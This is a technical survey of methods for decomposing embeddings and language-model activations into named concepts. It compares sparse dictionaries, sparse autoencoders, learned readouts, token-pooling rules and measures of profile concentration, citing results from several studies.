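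The competition makes the result less stable. Suppose the method can use only one concept. The embedding (0.98, 0.20) has cosines of 0.98 with "song" and 0.97 with "tune", so the method picks "song". For (0.97, 0.25), the cosines are 0.97 and 0.98, so it picks "tune". The two embeddings have a cosine of 0.999 with each other and almost the same cosine profiles, but their decompositions share no concept. If the method can use both concepts and λ is close to 0, the weights change less, from 0.57 for "song" and 0.45 for "tune" to 0.46 and 0.57. This change becomes more abrupt as the concept vectors get closer. An embedding closely related to tunes can therefore get a weight of 0 for "tune" just because "song" fitted slightly better.

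### Dictionaries of named concepts

If the dictionary consists of vectors for known words or phrases, every weight has a label. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) rebuilt the 300-number vectors of common English words from a dictionary of 3,000 other word vectors. He first removed 11 grammatical directions, such as one for nouns, so that grammar would not spread over the other weights. His weights can be negative. The result for "carbon" includes 0.79 × nitrogen, 0.30 × fossil, 0.13 × wood and 0.11 × global, along with several grammatical terms.

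A concept's label only hints at what the concept represents. In a classifier of film reviews, Templeton found a surprisingly large coefficient for the concept "shall". The words with the highest weights on it were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to CLIP, which matches images with captions, in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They built a dictionary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of captions. To limit the instability described above, they allowed no two concepts with a cosine above 0.9, a limit just high enough to keep both "song" and "tune". They subtracted separate means from CLIP's image and text embeddings because the two have different common directions.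 They set λ, usually between 0.2 and 0.3, so that 5 to 20 concepts remained per image.

The method assumes that the embedding of a combined input is a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images on one blank canvas and tried to reconstruct the canvas's embedding from those of the two images. The best weights were close to one half each, as expected, but the cosine with the true embedding was only about 0.76, which leaves roughly 40% of its squared length unexplained. For pairs of texts, the cosine was 0.88.

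SpLiCE's own reconstructions have a similar gap. Their cosine similarities to the original embeddings were often no better than those of reconstructions from a dictionary of random vectors, although they kept much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly information that has no meaning for people. Some of it does have meaning, though, because adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably on that dataset. Many of its classes are animal species whose names were too long or rare to be in the original dictionary.

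The concepts can still be informative. In the "woman" class of the CIFAR100 image dataset, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. The researchers checked the class's 600 images by hand and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

A flat dictionary has a further problem with general and specific concepts. If it contains both "animal" and "cat", the sparsest explanation of a cat image is "cat" alone, although the cat is also an animal. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, therefore fill the dictionary with differences between each concept and its parent. The vector for "cat" is then a sum along a path:

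cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal).

The hierarchical algorithm builds on orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the concept best aligned with the residual, refits the weights of all concepts chosen so far, and computes a new residual. The standard version can pick "animal" and then "vehicle". The hierarchical version considers only the children of the last concept on the path, and it keeps several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong. On three image collections, the hierarchical version recovered the concepts on the correct path more accurately than the standard version.

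The number of active concepts now depends on the taxonomy. In the ideal case every weight on the path is 1, so an image of a cat has three equal weights in the example above. The same embedding would have five if the taxonomy had two more levels between "mammal" and "cat", and one with the flat dictionary.

### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the embeddings. It is a small network with two parts. An encoder turns the embedding x into a long list of non-negative numbers z, most of them 0, and a decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction x̂. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of search models, gives the usual training objective as

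‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in z. This is the earlier objective with the dictionary as an additional unknown. Other versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit, as in *Xetrieval* (2026), which allows at most k non-zero numbers per embedding. The idea is not new: Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained such a network to turn word2vec and GloVe vectors into 1,000 mostly inactive features.

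The learned directions, called features, start out unnamed. To name a feature, researchers now usually have a language model work out what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The name can therefore be wrong even when the feature is useful.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tested whether the names convey what an embedding is about. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from SimLM, a model that finds relevant passages by comparing their embeddings with the query's. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as the embeddings have coordinates. GPT-4.1 mini then read the 30 passages that activated each feature most and described the feature in one to eight words.

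They sampled 600 passages and mixed each one with nine others chosen at random. Six graduate students in machine learning, none of them authors, saw the descriptions and strengths of the target passage's active features and tried to pick the matching passage from the ten. The students were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The descriptions clearly convey the subject of a passage. But ten random passages from such a large collection rarely share a subject, so the test shows little about whether the descriptions can distinguish passages on similar subjects.

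Park and colleagues multiplied each raw strength by the logarithm of the feature's rarity before showing it to the students, because features that are active in most passages tend to be abstract. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" ranked first with a raw strength of 4.94, while "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" had only 0.90. After the weighting, the values were 0.00 and 5.80. A step taken after the decomposition can therefore change both the order of the features in a profile and how concentrated the profile is.

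Park and colleagues also varied k, the average number of active features per embedding during training:

| k | Variance not reconstructed | Search score with reconstructions (original: 0.411) | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

The search score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, counting only the top ten results. For the last column, GPT-4.1 mini had to pick out the one passage that doesn't strongly activate a feature from among nine that do. It succeeded only 46% of the time when the test used SimLM's raw coordinates instead of features. Increasing the number of active features preserves more of the embedding but makes each feature less coherent.

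### Binary codes and two kinds of entropy

In a binary code, each feature is either on or off. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) trained a network to reduce text embeddings to a few such features, called bits, and to rebuild the embeddings from them. Their main example encodes 127,600 short news items in 16 bits each, with a target of six active bits per item. As with autoencoder features, the bits have no names. To interpret one bit, they compared two large groups of sports items whose codes differed only in that bit. About 46% of the items with the bit on mentioned a touchdown or a quarterback, compared with under 2% of those with the bit off, so the bit seems to separate American football from other sports.

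Iacus and Qi call a text's full pattern of bits its profile, and they report the entropy of these profiles. If p(b) is the share of texts with pattern b, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b).

The entropy was 11.32 bits per text, equivalent to 2^11.32 ≈ 2,560 equally common patterns. It measures how finely the code divides the collection into groups of texts, not how one text's weight is distributed over concepts. When the researchers doubled the code's length to 32 bits and kept the target at six active bits, the entropy rose to 14.20 bits, or about 19,000 equally common patterns. The average text still had about six active bits because the training objective penalises deviations from the target.

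The 16-bit code reconstructed only 16% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 24.5% for the first 16 principal axes. Six active bits are therefore a brief summary of a text and are weak evidence of how many concepts its embedding contains.

The second entropy is a penalty during training. The network first gives each bit a probability p of being on, and the objective includes the average of

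−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Binary entropy is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when p reaches 0 or 1, so penalising it pushes the network's probabilities towards 0 or 1. The average entropy was 0.0076 nats with the penalty and 0.3026 nats without it. The higher value is the entropy of a bit with a probability of about 0.09 or 0.91. The embeddings were the same in both cases, and removing the penalty slightly improved the reconstruction.

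### How the penalty sets the concentration

The effect of λ is easiest to see when the concept vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Each weight is then the concept's dot product with x minus λ, or 0 if that is negative. Take an embedding with dot products of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2 with five concepts that together rebuild it exactly:

| λ | Active concepts | Share of the top concept | Squared length not reconstructed |
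|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 83% | 67% |

The embedding is the same in every row. A top share of 83% is informative only alongside the reconstruction error, which here shows that two thirds of the embedding is missing. An embedding with the same top share but an error of 5% would consist mostly of one concept from the list.

Real dictionaries follow the same pattern. With Templeton's weaker penalty, words averaged 127 non-zero weights, and accuracy on word analogies was 83% with the rebuilt vectors, close to the 88% with the original vectors. With the stronger penalty, words averaged 20 non-zero weights, and accuracy with the rebuilt vectors was only 33%.

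Concentration depends on the training objective even when reconstruction errors are equal. Subramanian and colleagues added a penalty on activations that are close to neither 0 nor 1. At a comparable reconstruction error, the penalty made the representations 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec. Comparing two embeddings therefore requires the same dictionary and objective as well as similar errors.

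Penalties can have the same effect in models that do not reconstruct embeddings. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attached small modules to language models. These modules turn activations into scores for learned concepts, and the system makes its predictions from those scores. The training objective rewards accuracy, sparse activations, and concentrating the evidence in each example on a few concepts. When the system classified news texts by topic, the ten strongest concepts held 49.9% of the weight, compared with 10.3% for a similar system trained for accuracy alone. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.4% and 94.1% respectively.

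## Which methods recover the right concepts

To check whether the top concepts in a profile are right, researchers run several methods on the same labelled data and measure how often each method's results match the labels. Learned readouts usually match most often, but they are trained on labels that some of the other methods don't use, and the methods often differ in several ways at once.

### Properties of things in word vectors

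Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, compared cosine similarity with learned readouts on 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. Their labels came from the CSLB property norms. A property missing from the norms may still apply; for example, the volunteers described a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore verified their negative examples. They first used relations between properties (a bird must be an animal, and food almost certainly has no wheels) and checked the results by hand. They then asked crowd workers about more words, including many they had picked for being close to positive examples without having the property.

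The cosine method averaged the vectors of all words with a property and counted the n words nearest to this average as having it. The reported results use the best n for each property, out of values tried from 100 to 1,000. The learned readouts were a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. For most properties, each word was tested with readouts trained on all the other words.

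They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that have the property) and recall (the share of words with the property that the method flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

F1 depends on how common the property is in the test set. The last column below, calculated from the word counts, gives the F1 of a method that flags every word.

| Property | Words with / without it | Cosine neighbours | Logistic regression | Network | Flagging every word |
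|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| is an animal | 37 / 20 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| is made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

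The animal row is a harder test. Its readouts were trained on a separate set of words that are only animals or only foods, and the test included words like "chicken" and "rabbit", which can be both. In the matching test for food, logistic regression scored only 0.36 and the cosine method 0. The readouts assigned each word to its main sense, as one would expect if a word's fixed vector mostly reflects its most common use.

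Sommerauer and Fokkens infer that a property is encoded in the vectors if the classifiers find it and the cosine method does not. If neither finds it, the vectors may lack it. By this reasoning, word2vec represents whether something is dangerous or used in cooking, but represents colours poorly.

Their results include a counterexample to the first inference. They had expected wood to be missing from the vectors, yet logistic regression scored 0.84. Many of the negative examples for wood were animals and foods, so a classifier could succeed by separating those from everything else. They suspect the same problem with "black", where many of the positive examples were animals. Control tasks with random labels would not detect this bias, because animals lie close together in the embedding space.

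The cosine method was also a weak baseline. On six of the seven properties in the table, it did worse than flagging every word. One likely reason is the cut-off at 1,000 neighbours. These presumably come from the model's whole vocabulary, so a word can be closer to the average than every negative example and still be left out. The method also ignores the negative examples, so it cannot subtract what dangerous and harmless things have in common. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned a fairer test, a classifier whose only input is the cosine with the average. Without that test, we cannot tell how much of the gap on "dangerous" comes from the direction rather than the cut-off.

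The individual words are better evidence for their claim. Weapons dominated the dangerous examples in the set labelled only by crowd workers, but the classifiers also labelled cocaine, hepatitis C and the rhinoceros as dangerous. They labelled the giraffe and the zebra as not dangerous, and the network did the same for an imitation pistol. A readout that had learned only "weapon" would reject cocaine, hepatitis C and the rhinoceros and accept the imitation pistol. Logistic regression scored 0.86 on this set and the cosine method 0.61, so logistic regression's advantage did not depend on the biased negatives.

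A classifier's failure to recover a concept is weaker evidence that the embeddings lack it. The classifiers had only 24 yellow things to learn from, and neither had been tuned. For "yellow", the network still scored 0.23 higher than a baseline that flags every word, compared with 0.11 higher for "dangerous". The F1 for "yellow" is low partly because yellow things are rare in the test set.

A property such as danger is also a matter of degree. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) compares ways of finding directions for graded properties. The pole-based direction comes from pairs of opposite words, as in semantic projection. The fitted direction is the one that best matches human ratings, for example of how dangerous various animals are. Other versions combine the two, either by adding the pole words to the training data or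 by penalising the fitted direction for its distance from the pole-based ones.

With 300 coordinates and a few dozen rated animals, many directions can reproduce the ratings exactly, so the ratings alone cannot determine which to use. Ordinary regularisation picks the one with the smallest weights, while this penalty picks one close to what the pole words suggest. The penalty should help when the pole words are roughly right and do harm when they are misleading. Pole words can mislead, as when semantic projection's results for the cost of cities correlated negatively with human ratings.

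### Sentences about environment, society and governance

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, ran a similar comparison on four current language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B. They used an existing collection of sentences from company reports and news, with 2,000 for each of three topics. Three experts had labelled every sentence. The collection had 658 positive sentences for the environment, 804 for social matters and 538 for corporate governance.

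The learned readout has two stages. A ridge classifier reads each layer, and a logistic regression combines the layers' scores. Its main rival takes concept vectors from a Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM, and scores sentences by cosine. An RFM trains a nonlinear predictor f on labelled activations and computes the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) points in the direction in which the prediction for example i rises fastest. The RFM then retrains the predictor with M emphasising the directions that mattered, and repeats. The leading eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive, becomes the concept vector. A sentence's score is its cosine with this vector, averaged over all layers.

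Both methods therefore use labels, and the contest is not between supervised and unsupervised methods. The model's own answer is the only entry without training labels. Hazenoot and colleagues asked each model whether a sentence was about the topic and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no". These are the accuracies, with ranges over the four language models:

| Method | Test | Environmental | Social | Governance |
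|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear readout | 500 held-out sentences | 93.8–95.2% | 89.0–91.2% | 86.0–87.6% |
| Cosine with first RFM vector | same 500 sentences | 89.2–93.6% | 81.8–86.8% | 77.0–84.6% |
| Model's own answer | same 500 sentences | 86.4–93.0% | 80.4–83.6% | 75.6–84.2% |
| Embedding model with logistic regression | cross-validation | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Weighted word counts with logistic regression | cross-validation | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
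| Best classifier fine-tuned for the topic | published results | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The study's main figures for the learned readout come from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 1,600 sentences at a time and tests all 2,000, whereas the RFM trained on only 1,000. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore repeated the readout on the RFM's own split, which gives the figures in the first row. The readout still beat the first RFM vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average. After correction for multiple tests, the difference in accuracy was significant in five of the twelve. The readout beat the model's own answer by 6.1 points on average, and the difference was significant in nine combinations.

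For governance, always answering "no" would be right 73% of the time, and Gemma's own answers were barely better at 75.6%. The embedding model had lower accuracy than word counts, but its AUC was higher (0.918 against 0.894) and slightly above that of every activation readout in the main comparison. It ranked the sentences well but flagged too many, because the researchers had weighted the two classes equally during training. Only 65% of the sentences it flagged were about governance.

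The RFM vectors may have lost partly because the learned readout can give more weight to informative layers, whereas the cosine score averages all layers equally. The comparison therefore does not isolate the quality of the directions. The RFM was also more sensitive to the prompt placed around each sentence. Across seven prompts for governance, its accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points, compared with 3 to 5 for the readout at the last token. The main comparison mostly used different prompts for the two methods, chosen separately for each, but with the same prompt, the readout was more accurate than the first RFM vector in 20 of 21 cases.

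The RFM's raw scores are a reason not to read cosines as amounts of a concept. For environmental sentences in Gemma, the cosines averaged −0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so nearly all the sentences were almost at right angles to the concept vector. The tiny differences between them still separated the classes with an AUC of 0.975.

Hazenoot and colleagues measured how many labels a learned readout needs. With 100 training labels, the readout matched the first RFM vector trained on 1,000 in seven of the twelve combinations and the model's own answer in eight. With 250, it matched the RFM vector in nine and the model's own answer in eleven. For Llama on governance, accuracy rose from 79.5% with 100 labels to 83.5% with 250 and 87.6% with 1,000. These counts exclude the additional labelled sentences that the researchers had already used to choose the prompt and the way of combining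 tokens.

### Does a higher score mean more of the concept?

A concept profile is more useful if its scores reflect how much of each concept a text contains. To test whether they do, Hazenoot and colleagues built 30 ten-sentence paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10, where k is the number of sentences about the topic. They then computed the Spearman correlation between score and k, which is 1 when the score always rises with k.

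| Method | All paragraphs | Only paragraphs with 1 to 9 topic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Learned readout, averaging over tokens | 0.82–0.93 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Learned readout, best token rule for single sentences | 0.61–0.89 | 0.50–0.83 |
| Cosine, mean of five RFM vectors | 0.41–0.83 | 0.15–0.79 |

The lowest RFM result was for environmental sentences in Gemma, even though the same score had detected single sentences there with an AUC of 0.983. Evidently, a score can detect a concept almost perfectly without being a good measure of its quantity, since it can jump at the first relevant sentence and then stay flat.

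Averaging over tokens has a built-in advantage in this test. If the sentences did not influence each other and were equally long, the average activation of a paragraph would be the average of its sentences' activations, and a linear score would rise in equal steps with k. The RFM vectors use only the last token, so the fairest comparison is with the five combinations in which the learned readout also used the last token. The readout had the higher correlation in three of them and the RFM in two, so most of the winning method's lead may come from averaging and not from the readout.

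The paragraphs also mix sentences that are labeled yes or no, so they do not test whether one sentence is more environmental than another. That would require graded human labels.

### Sparse autoencoder features against plain readouts

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so comparing them with supervised readouts can show how much labels help. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were existing descriptions of autoencoder features. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the supervised methods received 144 labelled examples per concept. The test also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about bridges over rivers, a hard negative could be a text about the card game bridge.

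| Method | Use of the concept's labels | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | builds the direction | 0.942 |
| Logistic readout | fits the weights | 0.940 |
| Language model rating each text | none | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | picks the feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | fits the weights | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | none | 0.695 |

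The first two methods did not differ significantly. With only 144 examples per concept, fitted weights may have had little advantage over the difference of means. But when Wu and colleagues used the two methods' directions to steer the models, the difference of means scored 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 and the logistic readout scored 0.10. This gap fits the earlier distinction between concept directions and reading directions. The steering results for autoencoders are disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

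The two autoencoder rows differ in how the feature was chosen. Choosing a feature by its description gave an AUC of 0.695. Choosing the one that best separated the labelled examples raised it to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to the best method. So for most concepts, the dictionary seems to have contained a good feature, but the description pointed to the wrong one or was inaccurate about what the feature responds to. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the poor result to the descriptions, which tend to name particular tokens and miss abstract ideas.

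Two aspects of the data favour the supervised methods. Word counts did almost as well as the best readouts, so most of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so a readout could learn to distinguish GPT-4o mini's text from Gemma's. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this shortcut, but they appear only in the test. Adding 3,600 negatives per concept reduced positives to about 1% of the total but left the order of the methods largely unchanged.

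In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with classifiers trained on raw activations, using labelled data for both. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from detecting front-page headlines to judging grammar, and mainly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For the raw activations, they used five types of classifier, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a neural network.

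Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a user who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better test results with autoencoder readouts among the options. This avoids comparing the best of many autoencoder readouts with one rival, which would favour the autoencoders because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. With plentiful, balanced data, the user chose an autoencoder readout for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding those readouts made the average result slightly worse.

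They had expected the features to help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a small set of meaningful features leaves less room for overfitting. So they repeated the test with as few as two training examples and with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. The autoencoders had no advantage on average in either case. They also flipped up to half of the labels, which makes validation data unreliable, and compared one autoencoder readout directly with logistic regression. They again found no benefit.

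In eight tasks, the type of text also changed between training and testing, and the autoencoder readouts often generalised worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. It hardly responded to the phrase in other languages, so it represented an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

Individual features could still reveal things about the data. One feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels of a standard grammar dataset, and many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature did better than a readout of 128 features, which did better than logistic regression on the activations. The readouts had learned to reproduce the faulty labels,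 which played no part in training the feature. Logistic regression also helped to find mislabeled sentences, so finding them did not require an autoencoder.

A feature can also score high without detecting the intended concept. In a task to separate human-written from AI-written text, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Another feature detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone reading the profile by its labels would have missed the concept.

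### From token scores to a score for the whole text

Every result for a whole text or image also depends on how the researchers combined (pooled) its tokens. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and an irrelevant token's score for "reptile" varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If two tokens mention reptiles and score 5, the average score rises by only 0.05, which is less than its standard deviation of 0.07. The maximum score rises from about 2.7 to at least 5, which makes the mention of reptiles easy to detect.

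Averaging token scores detects a concept spread over the whole text better than taking the maximum. If formality raises every token's score by 0.5, the average rises by seven times its random variation, while the maximum rises only from about 2.7 to 3.2. The maximum also tends to grow with text length even when the concept is absent. It is only about 1.9 for 20 irrelevant tokens, so longer texts are more likely to pass a fixed cut-off.

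Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared pooling rules for concepts in images and texts. In the main experiment, they trained linear readouts on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and chose the best layer and cut-off for each concept and rule on validation data. These are the average F1 scores:

| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Model's own answer | Highest token |
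|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (texts) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (texts) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (texts) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest token outperformed the best alternative by 6 to 14 points in every case. The last token did about as well as a random one.

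The maximum could work well even if most tokens of a concept had high scores. To test whether they did, Goldberg and colleagues varied the cut-off. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's tokens exceeded it. A lower cut-off included more of these tokens but also too many unrelated ones. At the OpenSurfaces layers with the clearest separation, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. Most patches of a car, for example, may score no higher for "car" than the background does.

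They attribute this to attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens take in information from each other. In their simplified model, the concept score sᵢ of token i changes at each layer to

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the softmax over j of γsᵢsⱼ. A token with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so its score rises faster. Take 100 tokens, one with a score of 2, one with 1 and 98 with 0. With λ = γ = 1, one step changes the scores to about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.57, and the gap below them only to 1.13. After many such steps, attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores disappear. The model explains how an existing lead grows, but not why some tokens are ahead in the first place.

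Most of the concepts in these datasets occupy part of an image or text, which suits the maximum. Results were more mixed in the environmental, social and governance study. The last token worked best for environmental sentences, probably because the prompt ended with a question about the topic, which led the model to gather the evidence there. The last tokens in Goldberg and colleagues' study had no such role. Averaging was worse than the maximum at detecting a concept but was best at tracking how many sentences were about it.

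The term "max pooling" also covers two operations. Goldberg and colleagues score every token and take the highest score. Hazenoot and colleagues take the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens and then apply the readout, so the resulting vector may combine coordinates from many tokens and depends on the choice of axes. With mean pooling, the order makes no difference for a linear readout, because averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average vector. *AxBench* is ambiguous on pooling because its methods section specifies the maximum of the token scores, while its results section specifies the mean.

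Pooling can even decide which method seems better. When Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token, autoencoder readouts won on 2.2% of the datasets. When they took each feature's maximum over all tokens but left the rival readouts at the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then gave the rivals a learned form of pooling as well:

score = Σ_t α_t (x_t · v), with α_t = softmax over t of (x_t · q).

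The vector v scores each token, and q determines the weight of each score. The result is the mean score if q is zero, and close to the maximum score if q is a large multiple of v. When the competing methods could use this rule, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

### How close methods without labels come

Without labels for the concept, asking a language model gave the best results. In *AxBench*, its ratings were within 0.013 of the best AUC. In three of the four models tested on environmental sentences, the AUC of the model's own answer was not significantly lower than that of the learned readout. But these methods use the model's output rather than reading a concept from a vector. Among the methods that read vectors, autoencoder features came close in *AxBench* only when they were chosen with the help of labels.

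Most of the cosine methods also used labels. Sommerauer and Fokkens averaged labelled words, and the RFM trained on labelled sentences. None of the comparisons includes the cosine with the embedding of a concept's name, as in CES, or a lookup among stored activations, as in *LatentLens*. The results therefore favour learned readouts only over the cosine methods tested, and do not show how far those two would fall behind on the same data.

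| Study | Methods compared | Winner | Margin | Who saw labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerauer and Fokkens | Neighbours of the class average; logistic regression; small network | Learned readouts | 0.06 (wheels) to 0.70 (wood) in F1 for logistic regression | All, but the cosine method used only positives |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | Linear readout; cosine with first RFM vector; model's own answer | Linear readout | 4.3 points of accuracy over the RFM, 6.1 over the own answer | All except the own answer |
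| Wu and colleagues | Difference of means; logistic readout; autoencoder features | Tie between the first two | 0.025 in AUC over features chosen with labels, 0.247 over features chosen by description | All except features chosen by description |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Readouts of autoencoder features; readouts of activations | Readouts of activations | Autoencoders won on 2.2% of datasets, or 8.7% with pooling on both sides | Both, though the features themselves came from unlabelled text |
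| Goldberg and colleagues | Five ways to pool token scores; model's own answer | Highest token | 0.06 to 0.14 in F1 over the best alternative | All used labels to set the cut-off, except the own answer |

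## Measures of concentration

The right concepts can rank first in a profile even when its weight is spread over many concepts. Some of the studies above measured this spread in different ways. Ranjbar and colleagues added up the weight of the ten strongest concepts, while Templeton counted the non-zero weights. Such measures can give different answers about which of two profiles is more concentrated, because they treat small weights differently.

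Let p₁ to p_n be the weights of a normalised profile, however one derived them from the raw scores. Two invented profiles over five concepts are enough to make the measures disagree:

P = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0)

P has one strong concept and four weak ones. Q has two equally strong concepts, a weaker third and nothing else.

### Formulas and ranges

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest weights. It ranges from k/n, when all n weights are equal, to 1. The choice of k can change which of two readouts ranks as more concentrated. For example, the top concept has 60% of the weight in P and 40% in Q, but the top two have 70% in P and 80% in Q.

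The count of non-zero weights lies between 1 and n, and is 5 for P and 3 for Q. A tiny weight adds as much to the count as a large one, so moving 0.002 from the third concept in Q to the two empty ones raises Q's count from 3 to 5. Counting only weights above a cut-off avoids this problem, but the choice of cut-off can then determine which readout looks more concentrated. With a cut-off of 0.05, P has five concepts and Q has three, so Q looks more concentrated. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 reverses the order, because P then has only one concept while Q still has three.

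Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where a zero weight adds nothing. If we draw a concept at random, with the weights as probabilities, −ln pᵢ measures how surprising the result is, and H is the average surprise. It lies between 0, when one concept has all the weight, and ln n, when all weights are equal. Two rescaled versions are common. The exponential e^H lies between 1 and n, and the normalised entropy H/ln n lies between 0 and 1.

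The sum of squared weights, Σ pᵢ², is the probability that two independent draws give the same concept. It lies between 1/n and 1, so its inverse lies between 1 and n.

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the weights sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = (1/n) Σ (2i − n − 1) p₍ᵢ₎,

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest weight. It is 0 for equal weights and 1 − 1/n when one concept has everything. An equivalent formula uses the top-k shares T₁ to T_n:

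G = (2/n)(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n) − (n + 1)/n.

The Gini coefficient is therefore a rescaled average of the top-k shares over every possible k.

Hoyer's ratio compares the sum of the weights, which is 1 here, with the length of the weight vector:

Hoyer = (√n − 1/√(Σ pᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).

This measure is 0 when all concepts have equal weight and 1 when one concept has all the weight. For lists of the same length, it depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so the two measures rank profiles in the same order.

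| Measure | Range | P | Q | Sharper profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of non-zero weights | 1 to n | 5 | 3 | Q |
| Share of the top concept | 1/n to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | P |
| Share of the top two | 2/n to 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Q |
| Entropy | 0 to ln n | 1.23 | 1.05 | Q |
| Exponential of entropy | 1 to n | 3.41 | 2.87 | Q |
| Normalised entropy | 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 | Q |
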